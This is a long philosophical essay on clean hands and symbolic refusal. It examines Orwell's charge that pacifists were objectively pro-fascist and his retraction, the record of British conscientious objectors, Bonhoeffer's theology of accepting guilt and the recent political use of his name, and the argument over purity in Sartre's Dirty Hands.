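Hill's sceptics could say that "symbolic value" is just a dignified name for the pleasure of feeling pure. This objection applies more to Nozick than to Adams. In one of Nozick's examples, a person cooperates with somebody who may cheat him, because doing so stands for being a cooperative person, and Nozick wrote that such choices depend partly on the kind of person we wish to be. Williams would have called that a reflexive motive. Of the three chemists who turned down George's post, Martin and Ines might both score taking the job at −4, Martin because it would spoil his picture of himself and Ines because of what the gas does to people, and the formula would not distinguish between their reasons.

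So the objection succeeds against Martin, who sees his refusal as standing for his own goodness, but fails against Ines, whose refusal stands for her opposition to the gas.

Adams admitted that it would be selfish always to put the symbolic value of one's life ahead of consequences, and he warned against letting symbols replace whatever concrete good a person can do. But he argued that other people also have an interest in what the life of the person refusing stands for. We want friends and allies as well as useful people, so it matters to us what others are for and against. Most of us would mind if a friend joined in mocking us behind our backs, even if we never found out and it did us no harm. In the same way, a refusal may matter to the people it sides with even if, as often happens, they never hear of it.

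### When other people pay

The defence of Ines assumes that her refusal makes nobody but her worse off. Adams thought that when a symbolic act harms other people, it can lose its value if it does too much damage to the concerns it is meant to express. He said it would have been irresponsible of Bonhoeffer to refuse the Nazi salute if posing as a Nazi had given him a unique chance to overthrow the regime. Likewise, a protest on behalf of prisoners is a poor way to support them if it gets more of them shot.

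This is why Jim can hardly defend a refusal by its symbolic value. If he says that he is siding with the captives, they can answer that they are begging him to shoot, and that nineteen of them who could have lived will die if he refuses. He may still believe that killing the man would violate a constraint, but he would need to argue for that separately.

George's case is harder because his wife and children lose by his refusal, and they are not the people it is meant to side with. The refusal still means what he intends it to mean, so Adams's test does not count against it, but the income he gives up is theirs too. This objection would be much weaker if his wife shared his view and was willing to go without, though the children are too young to agree to anything.

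Some philosophers would apply a stricter rule. The Oxford Political Review's *The Success Condition for Protests* (2020) sets out the view that a protest is permissible only if its chance of success is good enough to justify the risks it imposes. This is reasonable for risks to other people, but applied to risks to oneself it would condemn the ghetto fighters, who had no such chance. The White Rose falls in between. Its members chose to risk their own lives, but Probst's children, who had chosen nothing, lost their father. The students were also trying to shorten a war that was killing other children's fathers, so the case for them does not rest on symbolism alone.

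When the only reason for an act is symbolic, Nozick's advice was to look for an alternative that is almost as satisfying and does less damage. The handover of MSF's hospital in Tanzania was somewhat similar, since it let the French section protest without abandoning its patients. George could refuse the laboratory job and take duller work for less money, if he can find any. If he can't, he has to decide how much his family should give up for a gesture that won't prevent any gas from being made.

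## Orwell's charge that pacifists were objectively pro-fascist

Critics of a hopeless protest say it does no good. In 1942 the English writer George Orwell went further and accused British pacifists of helping Hitler by refusing to support the war. Two years later he took back part of the accusation.

Orwell knew the pacifists he was attacking, having written for the *Adelphi*, a pacifist monthly. By 1942 he was making BBC radio programmes for India and writing for *Partisan Review*, a left-wing American magazine. In *London Letter*, Orwell (1942) told the magazine's readers that some English people had begun by renouncing violence and ended by championing Hitler, and that there was "no real answer" to the charge that pacifism is objectively pro-fascist. "Objectively" meant judged by effects, whatever the person intended. The usage was familiar on the Marxist left, and Orwell (1942) had referred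 his critic to Lenin when he made the same argument a little earlier.

Three younger writers sent angry replies: the poet and critic D. S. Savage; George Woodcock, who edited the anarchist review *Now*; and Alex Comfort, a poet and novelist who later wrote *The Joy of Sex*. The magazine printed their letters with Orwell's answer in its September–October issue as *Pacifism and the War* (Savage, Woodcock and colleagues, 1942).

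### The argument

In his answer, Orwell (1942), in *Pacifism and the War*, called the charge "elementary common sense". With the steps he took for granted filled in, it goes like this:

1. Anyone who hampers one side's war effort automatically helps the other side.
2. British pacifists hamper the British war effort.
3. Nobody can stand outside a war like this one.
4. The other side is the fascist side.
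5. So pacifism helps fascism, whatever pacifists intend.

The third premise deals with a pacifist who says he is hampering nobody and merely keeping out of the war. Orwell answered that such a man lives on food that British sailors risk their lives to bring him, and that his feeling of being above the struggle is an illusion that comes from money and security.

In a war between two sides, it is close to a truism that hampering one side's war effort helps the other, but this first premise establishes only the direction of the effect, not its size. A munitions worker who stays in bed with a hangover hampers the war effort, and so does a general who loses a battle, but nobody calls either of them pro-fascist. "Pro-fascist" must therefore mean more than the premise can support.

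### The pacifists' answers

Savage attacked the fourth premise. He thought that fascism was not confined to one nation, and that its marks included military discipline, the loss of private life and the state's falsification of ideas. He saw all of these growing in wartime Britain. Since pacifists opposed them all, he suggested that they might be the only genuine opponents of fascism. Orwell replied that pacifists exaggerated what the war was doing to Britain and avoided discussing what the world would be like if Germany and its allies ruled it. Orwell's argument was stronger. Savage had asked who could say that a British victory would be less disastrous than a German one, yet that same summer the students of the White Rose were telling their fellow Germans about the mass murder of Jews in Poland.

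Savage made a better objection when he said that, by Orwell's reasoning, a German or Japanese pacifist would be "objectively pro-British", which he thought puerile. Orwell agreed that such a person would be, and said this was why both countries could behead people for pacifist activities while encouraging pacifism among their enemies. He added that pacifist propaganda can work only where people are free to publish it, so it helps dictatorships however even-handed its writers are. That is a serious point, and it does not depend on anyone's motives. But a German who refused to fight might love Germany and care nothing for Britain, so calling him pro-British would not describe what he supports.

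Savage then weakened his claim to be neutral by writing, in *Pacifism and the War* (Savage and Woodcock, 1942), that he would do nothing to help either side win but felt there would be "a profound justice" in a German victory.

Woodcock defended *Now* by pointing out that only two of its fifty or so contributors were even reputed to have fascist tendencies, but he did not discuss the argument about effects. Woodcock and Comfort (1942), in *Pacifism and the War*, also attacked Orwell himself. Woodcock brought up Orwell's years as a colonial policeman in Burma and accused him of using the BBC to fool the Indian masses, and Comfort complained that he was "intellectual-hunting" again. Orwell asked why Woodcock had not tried to find out what he was doing before "accusing my good faith", a reasonable request that pacifists could also have made of Orwell.

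According to Fifth Estate's *George Orwell & Alex Comfort's World War II Debate*, Comfort's underlying objection was to any compromise with people who held or wanted state power, because he thought them always dangerous. Orwell had come to believe that only governments had the weapons and organisation to defeat the Nazis. The two continued their quarrel in verse in the British weekly *Tribune* in the summer of 1943, according to Literary Hub's *The Young Anarchist and Future Joy of Sex Author*.

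### What the objectors did

None of the three cited what pacifists were doing in the war, though this would have tested the second premise. In Britain, conscientious objectors to military service could put their case to a civilian tribunal. According to Northumbria University's *British Conscientious Objectors during the Second World War*, nearly 60,000 men did so, about 1 per cent of those conscripted, along with 900 women. The tribunals rejected 12,204 of the men and gave 3,577 complete exemption. About 45,000 did non-fighting work for the national effort, a figure that seems to include men who served unarmed in the army.

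Orwell could have known much of this. Three days before the date on his reply, the Minister of Labour, Ernest Bevin, told Parliament that tribunals had so far registered 26,123 men either unconditionally or on condition that they did civilian work, and had assigned another 13,221 to non-combatant service (Hansard 1942).

The civilian work was mostly farming, forestry, hospital work and social service, with coal mining added later, according to Men Who Said No's *World war 2*. In the army, 6,766 objectors served in the Non-Combatant Corps, and 465 of them volunteered for bomb disposal. The Friends Ambulance Unit, which had Quaker origins, had 1,300 members working for pocket money. Quakers in the World's *Friends Ambulance Unit (FAU) in WWII* says they trained as orderlies and porters in 80 understaffed hospitals. By the end of 1940, 200 of them were helping people bombed out of their homes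 in London. Others drove medical supplies across China. A group captured by the Germans on the Greek island of Kos went on treating British, Greek and German wounded.

In August 1940 only 1,935 of the 3,423 men whom tribunals had ordered into new civilian jobs had found and started them (Hansard, *Military Service Conscientious Objectors*). By the end of that year, though, 86 per cent of those registered for work on the land had got it (Hansard 1941). By June 1948 tribunals had registered 29,362 men on condition that they did civilian work, and the courts had convicted only 349 men of breaking their conditions (Hansard 1948). Many more objectors went to court for other offences, such as refusing military orders.

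Whether these men hampered the war effort depends on what they would have done instead. If a hospital porter would have been a keen infantryman, the army lost a soldier, though the hospital gained a porter. But most would have made reluctant infantrymen or gone to prison. Bristol Radical History Group's *The South West Tribunal* records that the economist William Beveridge said in a wartime broadcast that resentful conscripts were a source of weakness. Bevin told Parliament that tolerating objectors had been "of great benefit" to Britain's reputation abroad, though he was defending his own policy.

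Orwell's third premise also works against his conclusion. If nobody can stand outside the war, neither can an objector digging potatoes. He is feeding a country at war and perhaps freeing a farm labourer to fight, so judged only by his effects, he is against the fascists. Some pacifists refused civil defence work because they thought it too close to military activity. The charge fits them better, and it fits the men with complete exemption to the extent that they did nothing useful.

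Orwell was mainly attacking writers, however, and a persuasive pamphlet could do more damage than one man's refusal to carry a rifle. The authorities took this seriously enough to prosecute six members of the Peace Pledge Union, a pacifist organisation, over a poster saying that war would cease when men refused to fight. There is little sign in the registration figures that such propaganda was working. Hansard (1943) shows that objectors fell from 222 in every 10,000 men registering in October 1939 to 36 in 1942, though other things had changed by then, including the fall of France and the German attack on the Soviet Union, which brought Communists round to the war.

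The remark about sailors and food is a complaint about fairness. A man may be wrong to accept protection and leave the danger to others, even if his refusal helps no enemy. In Spartacus Educational's *Conscientious Objectors*, the wife of the actor David Markham, an objector, recalls that some neighbours in the village near Manchester where his family lived felt their sons might be killed getting food for his children. Glove makers in Yeovil refused to work beside an exempted man who earned four or five pounds a week while their sons fought for two shillings a day. An objector who volunteered for bomb disposal had a good answer to this complaint, but the exempted man in Yeovil had a weaker one.

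### Judging sincerity

The tribunals had to judge motives, and they did so differently from Orwell. They read each man's statement and any letters from people who knew him, and then questioned him. Judge Ernest Wethered, who chaired the tribunal in Bristol, said at its first hearing that it was concerned only with whether an applicant held his views conscientiously, not with whether it agreed with them.

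Wethered made a charge very like Orwell's in April 1942, when Joyce Allan, a 21-year-old teacher, became the first woman in Britain to register as an objector. He told her that if she was not taking part in resisting German aggression, she was helping the powers of evil. She answered that the evil she objected to was violence. He then exempted her on condition that she kept teaching. He could believe that she was doing harm and still find her sincere, because the two judgements rested on different evidence.

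Such hearings lasted about ten minutes on average, which left little time to examine a conscience, and the objectors themselves were not always sure. The folk musician Sydney Carter, who served in the ambulance unit, wrote twenty years later that he had convinced the tribunal but was not sure he had ever convinced himself, according to The Conversation's *Conscientious objectors in the second world war*. Some objectors did have the motives Orwell suspected. Members of the British Union of Fascists came before the Bristol tribunal, and a newspaper reported one hearing under the headline "Considers Hitler very clever".

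### The retraction

Orwell did not separate the effects of pacifism from the motives of pacifists in 1942. After saying that pacifists helped the enemy whatever they felt, he called some of them "objectively and to some extent emotionally pro-Fascist". His evidence for "emotionally" was a letter in which Comfort had argued that only complete military defeat could restore the health of literature. The letter is some evidence about Comfort, as Savage's remark about justice is about Savage, but not about the thousands of Methodist and Quaker pacifists.

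Two years later he was less sure of the argument. In his *Tribune* column *As I Please* on 9 June, Orwell (1944) complained that people used the phrase "playing into the hands of" to silence uncomfortable truths. He admitted that the accusation was often objectively true. Anyone who described the London slums accurately was liable to hear his words on Nazi radio a week later. But he asked whether writers were supposed to pretend there were no slums.

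On 8 December Orwell discussed the word "objectively" in a column. *Orwell Repudiates "Pacifism Is Objectively Pro-Fascist"* (Student Activism, 2010) reprints it. He described the argument that pacifists aid the Nazis by obstructing the war effort, and that their personal hostility to fascism is therefore irrelevant. He admitted that he had used this argument more than once, and now called it dishonest. Communists argued in the same way that Trotskyists, who followed Stalin's exiled rival, were fascists because criticising the Soviet Union helped Hitler. After making this argument, he said, they usually went back to accusing Trotskyists of deliberate treachery. Orwell had reason to recognise the trick, since he had fought in Spain in a militia whose members were later accused of working for the fascists, and he had defended them.

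Orwell also had a practical objection: "If you disregard people's motives, it becomes much harder to foresee their actions." Suppose a German agent approaches a pacifist whose job gives him access to military secrets. A pacifist who secretly favours the Nazis will sell the secrets and one who merely hates killing won't, even though the two may have acted the same way until then.

Patrick Mayhew's case shows that Orwell was right about this. He was a pacifist in the army's medical corps who volunteered to stay with the wounded near Dunkirk and won the Military Medal. In the summer of 1940, with a German invasion apparently close, he joined the combatant forces, although he still believed that Christians should not accept war. He did not want to "save his own soul" while his brothers and sisters committed mortal sins, and he said that he "had to join the damned". Anyone who had classed Mayhew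 with the British Union of Fascists because both refused to fight would have predicted his behaviour badly.

Orwell gave up the idea that helping an enemy is enough to show what sort of people pacifists are, but he did not take back the claim that they can help an enemy they hate. Showing that a pamphlet helped Germany takes evidence about its effect on readers, such as men who stayed out of the army because of it, while showing that its author wanted Germany to win takes evidence about the author, such as what he says to friends or does when the choice becomes dangerous. The phrase "objectively pro-fascist" makes it easy to prove the first claim and believe the second, because "pro" normally describes what someone wants.

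### Later versions of the charge

By 1945 Orwell distinguished between kinds of pacifist. Cusack's *Totalitarian Pacifism* quotes a passage from "Notes on Nationalism" in which Orwell wrote that most pacifists either belonged to obscure religious sects or simply objected to taking life. He thought a minority of intellectual pacifists were really moved by hatred of western democracy and admiration for totalitarianism. As evidence he said that the younger ones directed nearly all their disapproval at Britain and the United States, and condemned violence only when it was used to defend western countries. This is relevant evidence of motive, though he named nobody. It is not conclusive, because a British writer may criticise Britain most simply because Britain acts in his name.

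Orwell examined Gandhi's motives more carefully in "Reflections on Gandhi" (1949). In 1942 he had laughed at the idea that Gandhi was a success for non-violence and said that British officials found him useful. In the later essay he asked how far Gandhi had been moved by vanity, by the picture of himself as a humble old man on a praying mat shaking empires. He thought a proper answer would require studying Gandhi's acts and writings in great detail, and he ended with a good deal of respect for him. He still pressed pacifists about the effects of their position, asking how they would have saved the Jews without war. He thought most western pacifists dodged this question, but he credited Gandhi with an honest, if appalling, answer, which was that the German Jews should have committed collective suicide to rouse the world against Hitler.

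Orwell's retraction has always been less well known than his charge. Student Activism (2010) complained that the 1942 attack still circulated widely while the later column had become relatively obscure. "Notes on Nationalism" has also been quoted selectively. Eight days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the political commentator Andrew Sullivan posted its lines about the minority on his blog under the title *Orwell Now* (Sullivan, 2001). He left out the preceding sentence about the majority and added no comment. He did not say whom he had in mind, so readers could apply Orwell's description to any American who doubted that war was the right response, without reading anything that person had written.

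## Bonhoeffer on accepting guilt

Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the theologian who told his friend Eberhard Bethge to give the Hitler salute, argued that a person who acts responsibly for others may have to do wrong, and that holding back to stay innocent makes him guiltier still. This is much like the position of Patrick Mayhew, who went to war without claiming that it was right for a Christian to fight. Bonhoeffer developed the argument in drafts for a book called *Ethics* while he was helping a conspiracy against Hitler. The Nazis hanged him in April 1945, before he could finish the book, and Bethge published the drafts after the war.

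### From responsibility to guilt

Bonhoeffer understood responsibility as acting on behalf of other people, as a parent acts for a child. He thought that someone who does this answers to God for what happens to those people, and has to respond to the situation he is in. According to the theologian Christine Schliesser, in *In jedem Fall schuldig* ("Guilty in Any Case"), accepting guilt is one of four elements in this account and takes up barely two pages of Bonhoeffer's book.

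Bonhoeffer thought that a responsible person normally keeps the law, but that in some extreme situations keeping it would mean failing the people he is responsible for. Bonhoeffer borrowed Machiavelli's word *necessità* for these situations. His examples of what someone might then have to do include killing, lying and seizing property in war. The law, whether human or divine, remains in force even when the responsible person breaks it. Bonhoeffer would say that someone should tell a lie that saves a family from deportation but must answer for it as a sin, whereas a utilitarian would say that the lie is simply right.

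Bonhoeffer based his account of accepting guilt on the life of Christ. This Side of Sunday's *Bonhoeffer on the 'sinless-guilt' of Jesus* (2015) quotes him as writing that Jesus cared about real human beings, not his own goodness, and took on their guilt because he loved them. People who try to avoid guilt "place their personal innocence above their responsibility for other human beings", and so become "even more egregiously guilty". Schliesser says they can choose only between one guilt and another.

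Glover's version of the clean-hands charge is that a person who protects his purity at others' expense is too concerned with himself. Bonhoeffer thought that such a person also fails to stay pure, because he is guilty of abandoning other people.

But the accusation applies only to people who refuse for the sake of their own innocence. It fits Martin, who turned down weapons work because he admired himself for doing so. The woman who will not murder a stranger to stop a gang from murdering five people may be refusing for the stranger's sake, in which case she is not putting her innocence above anybody. To show that she is guilty too, Bonhoeffer would have to argue that her responsibility for the five outweighs her responsibility for the stranger.

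### Why decent people failed

At the end of 1942 Bonhoeffer wrote *After Ten Years*, an essay for three friends about what they had learned from ten years of Nazi rule. De Gruchy (2006), in *The ethics of responsible action*, describes it as a Christmas gift to Bethge and two fellow conspirators, Hans Oster and Bonhoeffer's brother-in-law Hans von Dohnanyi. In the essay, Bonhoeffer asked who had stood firm and described the decent people he had seen fail (Broadleaf Books translation).

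In Bonhoeffer's account, reasonable people tried to repair things by being fair to every side and were crushed between the colliding forces. Fanatics fought evil with a pure principle and exhausted themselves on trivial matters, like a bull charging the cape instead of the man holding it. The man who relied on conscience alone met evil in so many respectable disguises that he settled for soothing his conscience, and he never saw that a bad conscience can be healthier than a deceived one. The man of duty left responsibility to whoever gave the orders, and would end up doing his duty to the devil as well.

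Others withdrew into private virtue and kept quiet about the injustice around them. In another translation, *Who can resist temptation?*, Bonhoeffer says that such a man can avoid "dirtying his hands with responsible action" only by deceiving himself, and that what he has left undone will either torment him or make him a hypocrite.

Bonhoeffer was nearly as worried about the man who acts and cares more about doing what is necessary than about keeping a clean conscience. This man will accept something bad to prevent something he thinks is worse, and may no longer notice that the thing he prevented would have been better. So the essay gives little support to people who pride themselves on making hard compromises.

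Bonhoeffer's account is impressionistic, though, and he named none of the people he had in mind. The White Rose students do not fit it well. They too appealed to duty, and principle does not seem to have led them to waste their strength on trivial things.

Bonhoeffer thought that only someone ready to give up reason, principles, conscience, freedom and virtue when God calls him to act will stand firm. He believed that Germans had learned to obey so well that they lacked the idea of acting freely against orders, and that they had swung between having no scruples and being tormented by scruples that never led to action.

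### The limits he set

Bonhoeffer did not want people to make a habit of breaking the law. He wrote that the basic laws of human life tolerate a trespass that is "very brief, singular, and, in the individual case, necessary". The trespass is still a fault, and only the quick restoration of the law can justify it. He predicted that anyone who turned necessity into a principle would be destroyed by the laws they had set aside.

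For the same reason, Bonhoeffer offered no rule about when to act. Schliesser points out that he never demanded that others follow him into the resistance. She finds two further limits in *Ethics*. Nobody has to take on more guilt than they can bear without breaking, and love of God and neighbour restricts what a person may do.

Finally, Bonhoeffer holds that someone who becomes a sinner through responsible action cannot acquit himself by arguing that he did nothing wrong, and must rely on God's promise of forgiveness.

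Jim would stay within these limits if he fired, provided that he did not go home believing that shooting captives is sometimes fine. George's case is different because the laboratory job would mean years of weapons work, which is neither brief nor singular, even if he took it to keep a more zealous man out.

Bonhoeffer only partly kept to the limits. By the time he wrote the essay, he had been deceiving the authorities for about two years. He seems to have felt the strain, because he wrote that he and his friends had become cunning and learned to speak equivocally, and he wondered whether they were still of any use.

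### What Bonhoeffer did

Dohnanyi worked for the Abwehr, German military intelligence, where some officers were plotting against Hitler. He got Bonhoeffer taken on as an agent, officially to gather information through his church contacts abroad, but Bonhoeffer actually carried messages for the conspirators. In Sweden in 1942 he told George Bell, an English bishop, about their plans so that Bell could inform the British government. He also wrote fictitious travel diaries to support his intelligence reports.

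The Gestapo arrested Bonhoeffer on 5 April 1943, and prosecutors charged him with undermining military strength. They found proof of his resistance work only after a bomb failed to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944. The regime also executed his brother Klaus and his brothers-in-law Dohnanyi and Rüdiger Schleicher.

The familiar story is that Bonhoeffer was a pacifist until the crimes of the war persuaded him to join a plot to kill Hitler. Plough's *Was Bonhoeffer Willing to Kill?* says this story has made his name useful for winning arguments against pacifism. In *Bonhoeffer the Assassin?* (2013), Mark Thiessen Nation, Anthony Siegrist and Daniel Umbel rejected it. Frick (2015), reviewing the book, quotes their thesis that it is "highly unlikely that Bonhoeffer was involved in any assassination attempts". They argued that his theology had stayed basically the same since 1932, and that he left no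 text that tried to justify such attempts.

DeJonge (2013), in another review, noted that readings of Bonhoeffer as committed to nonviolence to the end tend to come from people sympathetic to the Mennonites and other Anabaptists, for whom pacifism is central. That sympathy might explain why they looked for the evidence, but it does not show that they misread it. Patheos' *Was Dietrich Bonhoeffer a Would-Be Assassin?* defended Bethge, whose long biography is the main source for the usual account, as a scholar and family member with no ulterior motive. Bethge was close enough to know, but he was also a devoted friend and so not a neutral witness.

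If "involved" means planning an attack or handling a bomb, the three authors may well be right. Bonhoeffer had been in prison for more than a year when the July bomb went off. But he knowingly helped men who meant to overthrow Hitler and, in some cases, to kill him. On Kutz's principle, that makes Bonhoeffer accountable for the plot. A theory of accepting guilt would have been relevant to him even if he never expected to hurt anybody himself.

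It is uncertain whether Bonhoeffer's theory of accepting guilt moved him to join the plot against Hitler. Puffer (2019), in *Three Rival Versions of Moral Reasoning*, argues that it was neither the basis for his role in the plot nor the main theme of *Ethics*. He reads it as a short-lived thought experiment that Bonhoeffer criticised and reworked in later chapters. The essay Bonhoeffer wrote for his friends at the end of 1942 shows he still thought responsible action could make someone a sinner. But the drafts don't support treating the two famous pages on accepting guilt as his settled view.

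### What depends on Christian belief

Even a Christian may doubt the step from Christ's acceptance of guilt to that of his followers, which Schliesser calls not entirely unproblematic. Bonhoeffer's German word for accepting guilt, *Schuldübernahme*, can mean taking on other people's guilt or becoming guilty oneself. In Christian teaching, Jesus bears the guilt of wrongs that others committed, whereas a conspirator who lies or kills commits the wrong himself. Bonhoeffer pointed out that Jesus broke the Sabbath and did not always honour his parents, but these acts are far less serious than killing a man.

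An unbeliever can accept much of the rest of Bonhoeffer's view. He can agree that keeping oneself innocent may be a way of failing other people, and that a law broken in an emergency still binds the person who broke it, much as Walzer thought a politician can be right to do something and still be guilty of doing it. He can also try to restore the law as soon as possible.

Without God, a man who kills an innocent person to save others cannot count on mercy, because the person with the best claim to forgive him is dead. He can admit what he did, accept whatever punishment a fair court gives him and help the dead person's family, but none of this guarantees that anyone will forgive him. He also cannot hope that someone who sees into his heart will judge his motives correctly.

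### Can accepting guilt be a form of self-regard?

A person might accept guilt in order to see himself as brave enough to be guilty. Williams's point about reflexive motives applies to accepting guilt as much as to preserving innocence. In some ways the temptation is greater, because Bonhoeffer taught that a person who becomes guilty out of love is following Christ, which is a very flattering way to see oneself.

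Bonhoeffer saw some of the danger of moral self-indulgence. He wrote that the responsible question is "not how I extricate myself heroically from a situation" but how the next generation is to live. He also told his friends that they were not Christ and should not torture themselves over burdens they could not carry. He thought it much easier to suffer publicly and with honour than in obscurity and disgrace.

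Bonhoeffer was less cautious about confession. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Confession*, he says that a Christian should not apportion blame but should acknowledge that his own sin "is to blame for all", and he denies that this is morbid egotism. He may be right if such a confession stops people from excusing themselves by pointing to someone worse. But people who suffered under the Nazis had good reason to want blame apportioned, because a churchman who kept silent and a guard who beat prisoners did different things. Someone who says he is to blame for everything may also never admit what he himself did.

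So Bonhoeffer's warnings do not rule out vanity in people who use his ideas. The question we asked about the woman with the onion applies to them too. Someone who dreads having to lie to protect a family would be relieved to hear that the family had escaped without his help. If he is disappointed, he probably cared more about being the one to lie for them than about their safety.

### Who decides that it is an emergency?

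The other worry is that someone could do almost anything and excuse it by how heavily it weighs on him. Himmler stressed how hard the killing had been for his men, but Bonhoeffer's theory does not excuse it, because it does not treat feeling burdened as a justification. It also requires love of neighbour, and Himmler's men were murdering their neighbours as a matter of policy. Someone who does wrong because he expects forgiveness would also be relying on what Bonhoeffer had earlier called cheap grace, forgiveness without repentance.

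A sincere person who is mistaken about the emergency is a more difficult case. He loves his neighbours, has thought for months and believes that only violence will save them. Bonhoeffer gives him no rule to check this belief against and does not require him to persuade anyone. *Freedom, Responsibility, and Moral Agency* argues that Bonhoeffer's account of responsibility for others is a lasting contribution, but that he says too little about the agent's accountability to them. This seems right, although his circumstances partly explain the gap, since a conspirator in Berlin in 1942 could not publish his reasons or defend them in an honest court.

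American politics has shown how much this matters. Eric Metaxas, a conservative radio host who wrote a bestselling biography of Bonhoeffer, posted that "Biden is our Hitler", meaning the Hitler of 1933 and 1934, and referred readers to his book. In 2024 the studio Angel advertised a film about Bonhoeffer with a picture of him holding a gun and a question about how far people would go for what is right. The foreword to Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next presidency, used Bonhoeffer's idea of cheap grace to criticize policies on refugees and the environment.

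In October 2024, 86 of the 100 adult descendants of Bonhoeffer's siblings signed a statement saying that the far right was distorting his legacy. *Bonhoeffer family to Eric Metaxas* (Fea, 2024) reprints it alongside a statement by scholars, who warned that comparing present-day America to Nazi Germany was false and might encourage violence. The scholars called the picture of Bonhoeffer with a gun "patently false" and said that he supported the coup but refused to give it a Christian justification. More than 800 people signed the scholars' statement, according to Baptist Standard's *Scholars and family*. Some actors in a new film about Bonhoeffer also spoke out against the misuse of his name (Hale, 2024, *Actors in New Bonhoeffer Film Speak Out*). Far-right figures then attacked the family in the media, according to The World's *The tug-of-war over an anti-Nazi pastor's legacy* (2025).

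Bonhoeffer's relatives know what their parents and grandparents told them about him, but this can't establish what he would have thought of an American election. His admirers on the right aren't the only people who use him carelessly. Haynes (2024) mentions a letter to a Tennessee newspaper arguing that Christians who backed Trump did so by choice, whereas German Christians supported Hitler because they "saw what happened to Dietrich Bonhoeffer". But the regime killed Bonhoeffer twelve years after Hitler took power, so his death can't explain their support before then.

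The scholars' objection to the comparison is stronger, because Bonhoeffer thought a trespass could be necessary only in an extreme situation. He was writing in a country where people could not vote the government out, sue it or criticise it in print, whereas Americans could do all three in 2024. Someone who believes that a president of either party is another Hitler may be sincere, and may suffer over what he thinks he has to do, but he would still have to show that nothing lawful was left to try.

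## Sartre's Dirty Hands and the case against political purity

In Jean-Paul Sartre's *Dirty Hands* (1948), the play that gave Walzer the term "dirty hands", the party leader Hoederer lies to his own followers whenever the work seems to require it. He doesn't seek forgiveness, whereas Bonhoeffer thought that a responsible person might have to break the law briefly in an emergency and would need forgiveness for it. Hoederer's speech about purity is still one of the fiercest versions of the clean-hands charge.

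Sartre set the play in Illyria, an invented country fighting on Germany's side in the Second World War. In 1943 an underground communist party and a rival group of liberals and nationalists are both working against the Regent's fascist government. Hoederer has won the party committee's permission to negotiate with the Regent and the rival group. Louis, who lost the vote, decides to have him killed and gives the job to Hugo, a rich man's son of about twenty who writes for the party newspaper and is tired of writing while his comrades die. Hugo becomes Hoederer's secretary and moves into his house with his wife, Jessica, bringing a revolver.

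Ten days later Hugo still hasn't fired, and Jessica gets the two men to argue instead. Hoederer argues on practical grounds that the party is too weak to win a civil war. The Soviet army will soon arrive, but peasants will hate any government that foreign soldiers install, and a revolt will overthrow it when the soldiers leave. If the party joins a coalition as a minority, the other parties will take the blame for unpopular measures, and in two years the country will turn to the communists. A deal would also stop the fighting and, he estimates, save hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

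Hugo answers that the party would spend years defending measures it despises and protecting the men who killed its members. He adds that Hoederer could do this only by lying to his comrades, and Hoederer agrees.

### The speech about purity

Hoederer then tells Hugo that purity is an idea for "a yogi or a monk" and that intellectuals use it as a pretext for doing nothing. He says his own hands are dirty up to the elbows, and asks whether Hugo thinks anyone can govern innocently.

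Hugo is an odd target for the charge of keeping one's hands clean, because he has volunteered to commit a murder. When he protests that he isn't afraid of blood, Hoederer replies that red gloves are elegant and that "the rest" is what scares Hugo, meaning the lying and the bargaining. So Hugo is squeamish about compromise but fairly relaxed, at least in theory, about killing.

Hoederer's speech works best against someone who refuses to do something and then does nothing else. It has little force against the British objectors who refused to fight but carried stretchers, or against a politician who won't order torture but keeps the police searching.

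Hoederer also accuses Hugo of loving principles rather than people. He has just asked whether Hugo could cross out a hundred thousand men with the stroke of a pen, and Hugo has answered, with difficulty, that if there is no other way, so much the worse. That answer strongly supports the accusation, and Hugo makes it worse by saying that he cares about what people can become, not what they are.

But a person can hold a principle for other people's sake. The woman who won't murder a stranger may refuse for the stranger's sake. Hugo grew up in a house where everyone lied, and the party was the first place where he could trust anybody. Its members risk their lives based on what their leaders tell them. Hoederer is right that no army keeps each soldier informed hour by hour. But a soldier who hasn't been told the plan still knows whom he is fighting, whereas a party member shot by the Regent's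 police while his leaders bargain with the Regent may not know what he is dying for.

### Why Hugo fired

By the next morning Hoederer has learned of the plot. He deliberately turns his back to pour coffee, and Hugo can't shoot. Hoederer takes the gun and offers to help him. He says Hugo wanted to prove he could act and chose the hard way, as if collecting credit in heaven, and that a good journalist is worth more than a poor assassin.

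This is close to what Williams meant by moral self-indulgence, except that Hugo wants to get his hands dirty. He wants to be the sort of man who has killed for the cause. His code name is Raskolnikov, after the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. Olga, the comrade who recommended him, has already told him that the party doesn't exist to give him chances to play the hero.

Hugo goes for a walk and decides to accept Hoederer's help. He comes back to find Hoederer kissing Jessica, grabs the revolver and shoots him. As he dies, Hoederer tells his bodyguards that he has been sleeping with Hugo's wife. The lie saves Hugo's life by making the killing look like an act of jealousy.

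Two years later, when Hugo comes out of prison, he can't say why he killed Hoederer. If he had opened the door two minutes earlier or later, he would not have fired. He had wanted a crime to hang round his neck like a stone, but he finds it weighs nothing.

The party, on Soviet advice, has meanwhile made the deal that Hoederer wanted and now honours him as a hero. Hugo laughs until he cries when he learns this. Hoederer seems to have been right, since Olga says the deal has probably saved a hundred thousand lives. But she adds that the Germans invaded at once, a danger Hoederer had not mentioned when he pressed Hugo with the number of lives at stake. The party has also lied to its members about the killing, and Olga's excuse, that you can't tell troops the whole truth, is nearly the one Hoederer gave.

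Hoederer's claim that all means are good when they are effective creates a further difficulty for him. Louis thought that killing Hoederer would be effective, so Hoederer's own rule would let him complain only that Louis had miscalculated.

Olga can save Hugo if he agrees to forget the killing and take a new name. Otherwise the men waiting outside will shoot him. He refuses, because if he disowns the act, Hoederer died by accident, over a woman. Hugo wants Hoederer to have died for his policy, even though Hugo still thinks that policy was wrong. He kicks the door open and shouts "Unsalvageable!" In Sartre's earlier play *The Flies*, Orestes says that a crime its doer disowns becomes no man's crime, and Hugo seems to claim the killing for the same reason.

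Hugo's choice to die is hard to interpret. He gives up his life for a motive he may not have had, and Hoederer, who tried to save him even while dying, would surely have called it a waste. A suspicious viewer could see Hugo striking one more pose. But he is also refusing to help the party hide the truth about the death of a man he loved, which shows as much concern for Hoederer as for himself. He might not have been able to say whether he was acting more for Hoederer or for himself.

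### What Sartre and the Communists made of it

Many people saw the play as an attack on communism. A profile of Sartre in the New Statesman (2017) calls it the most effective counter-revolutionary play of the cold war. The headline of the review in the French Communist daily *L'Humanité* said that Monsieur Sartre had dirty hands (cited in Cohen-Solal 2005). Another Communist critic accused him of selling his last scraps of honour for thirty pieces of silver and some American soup.

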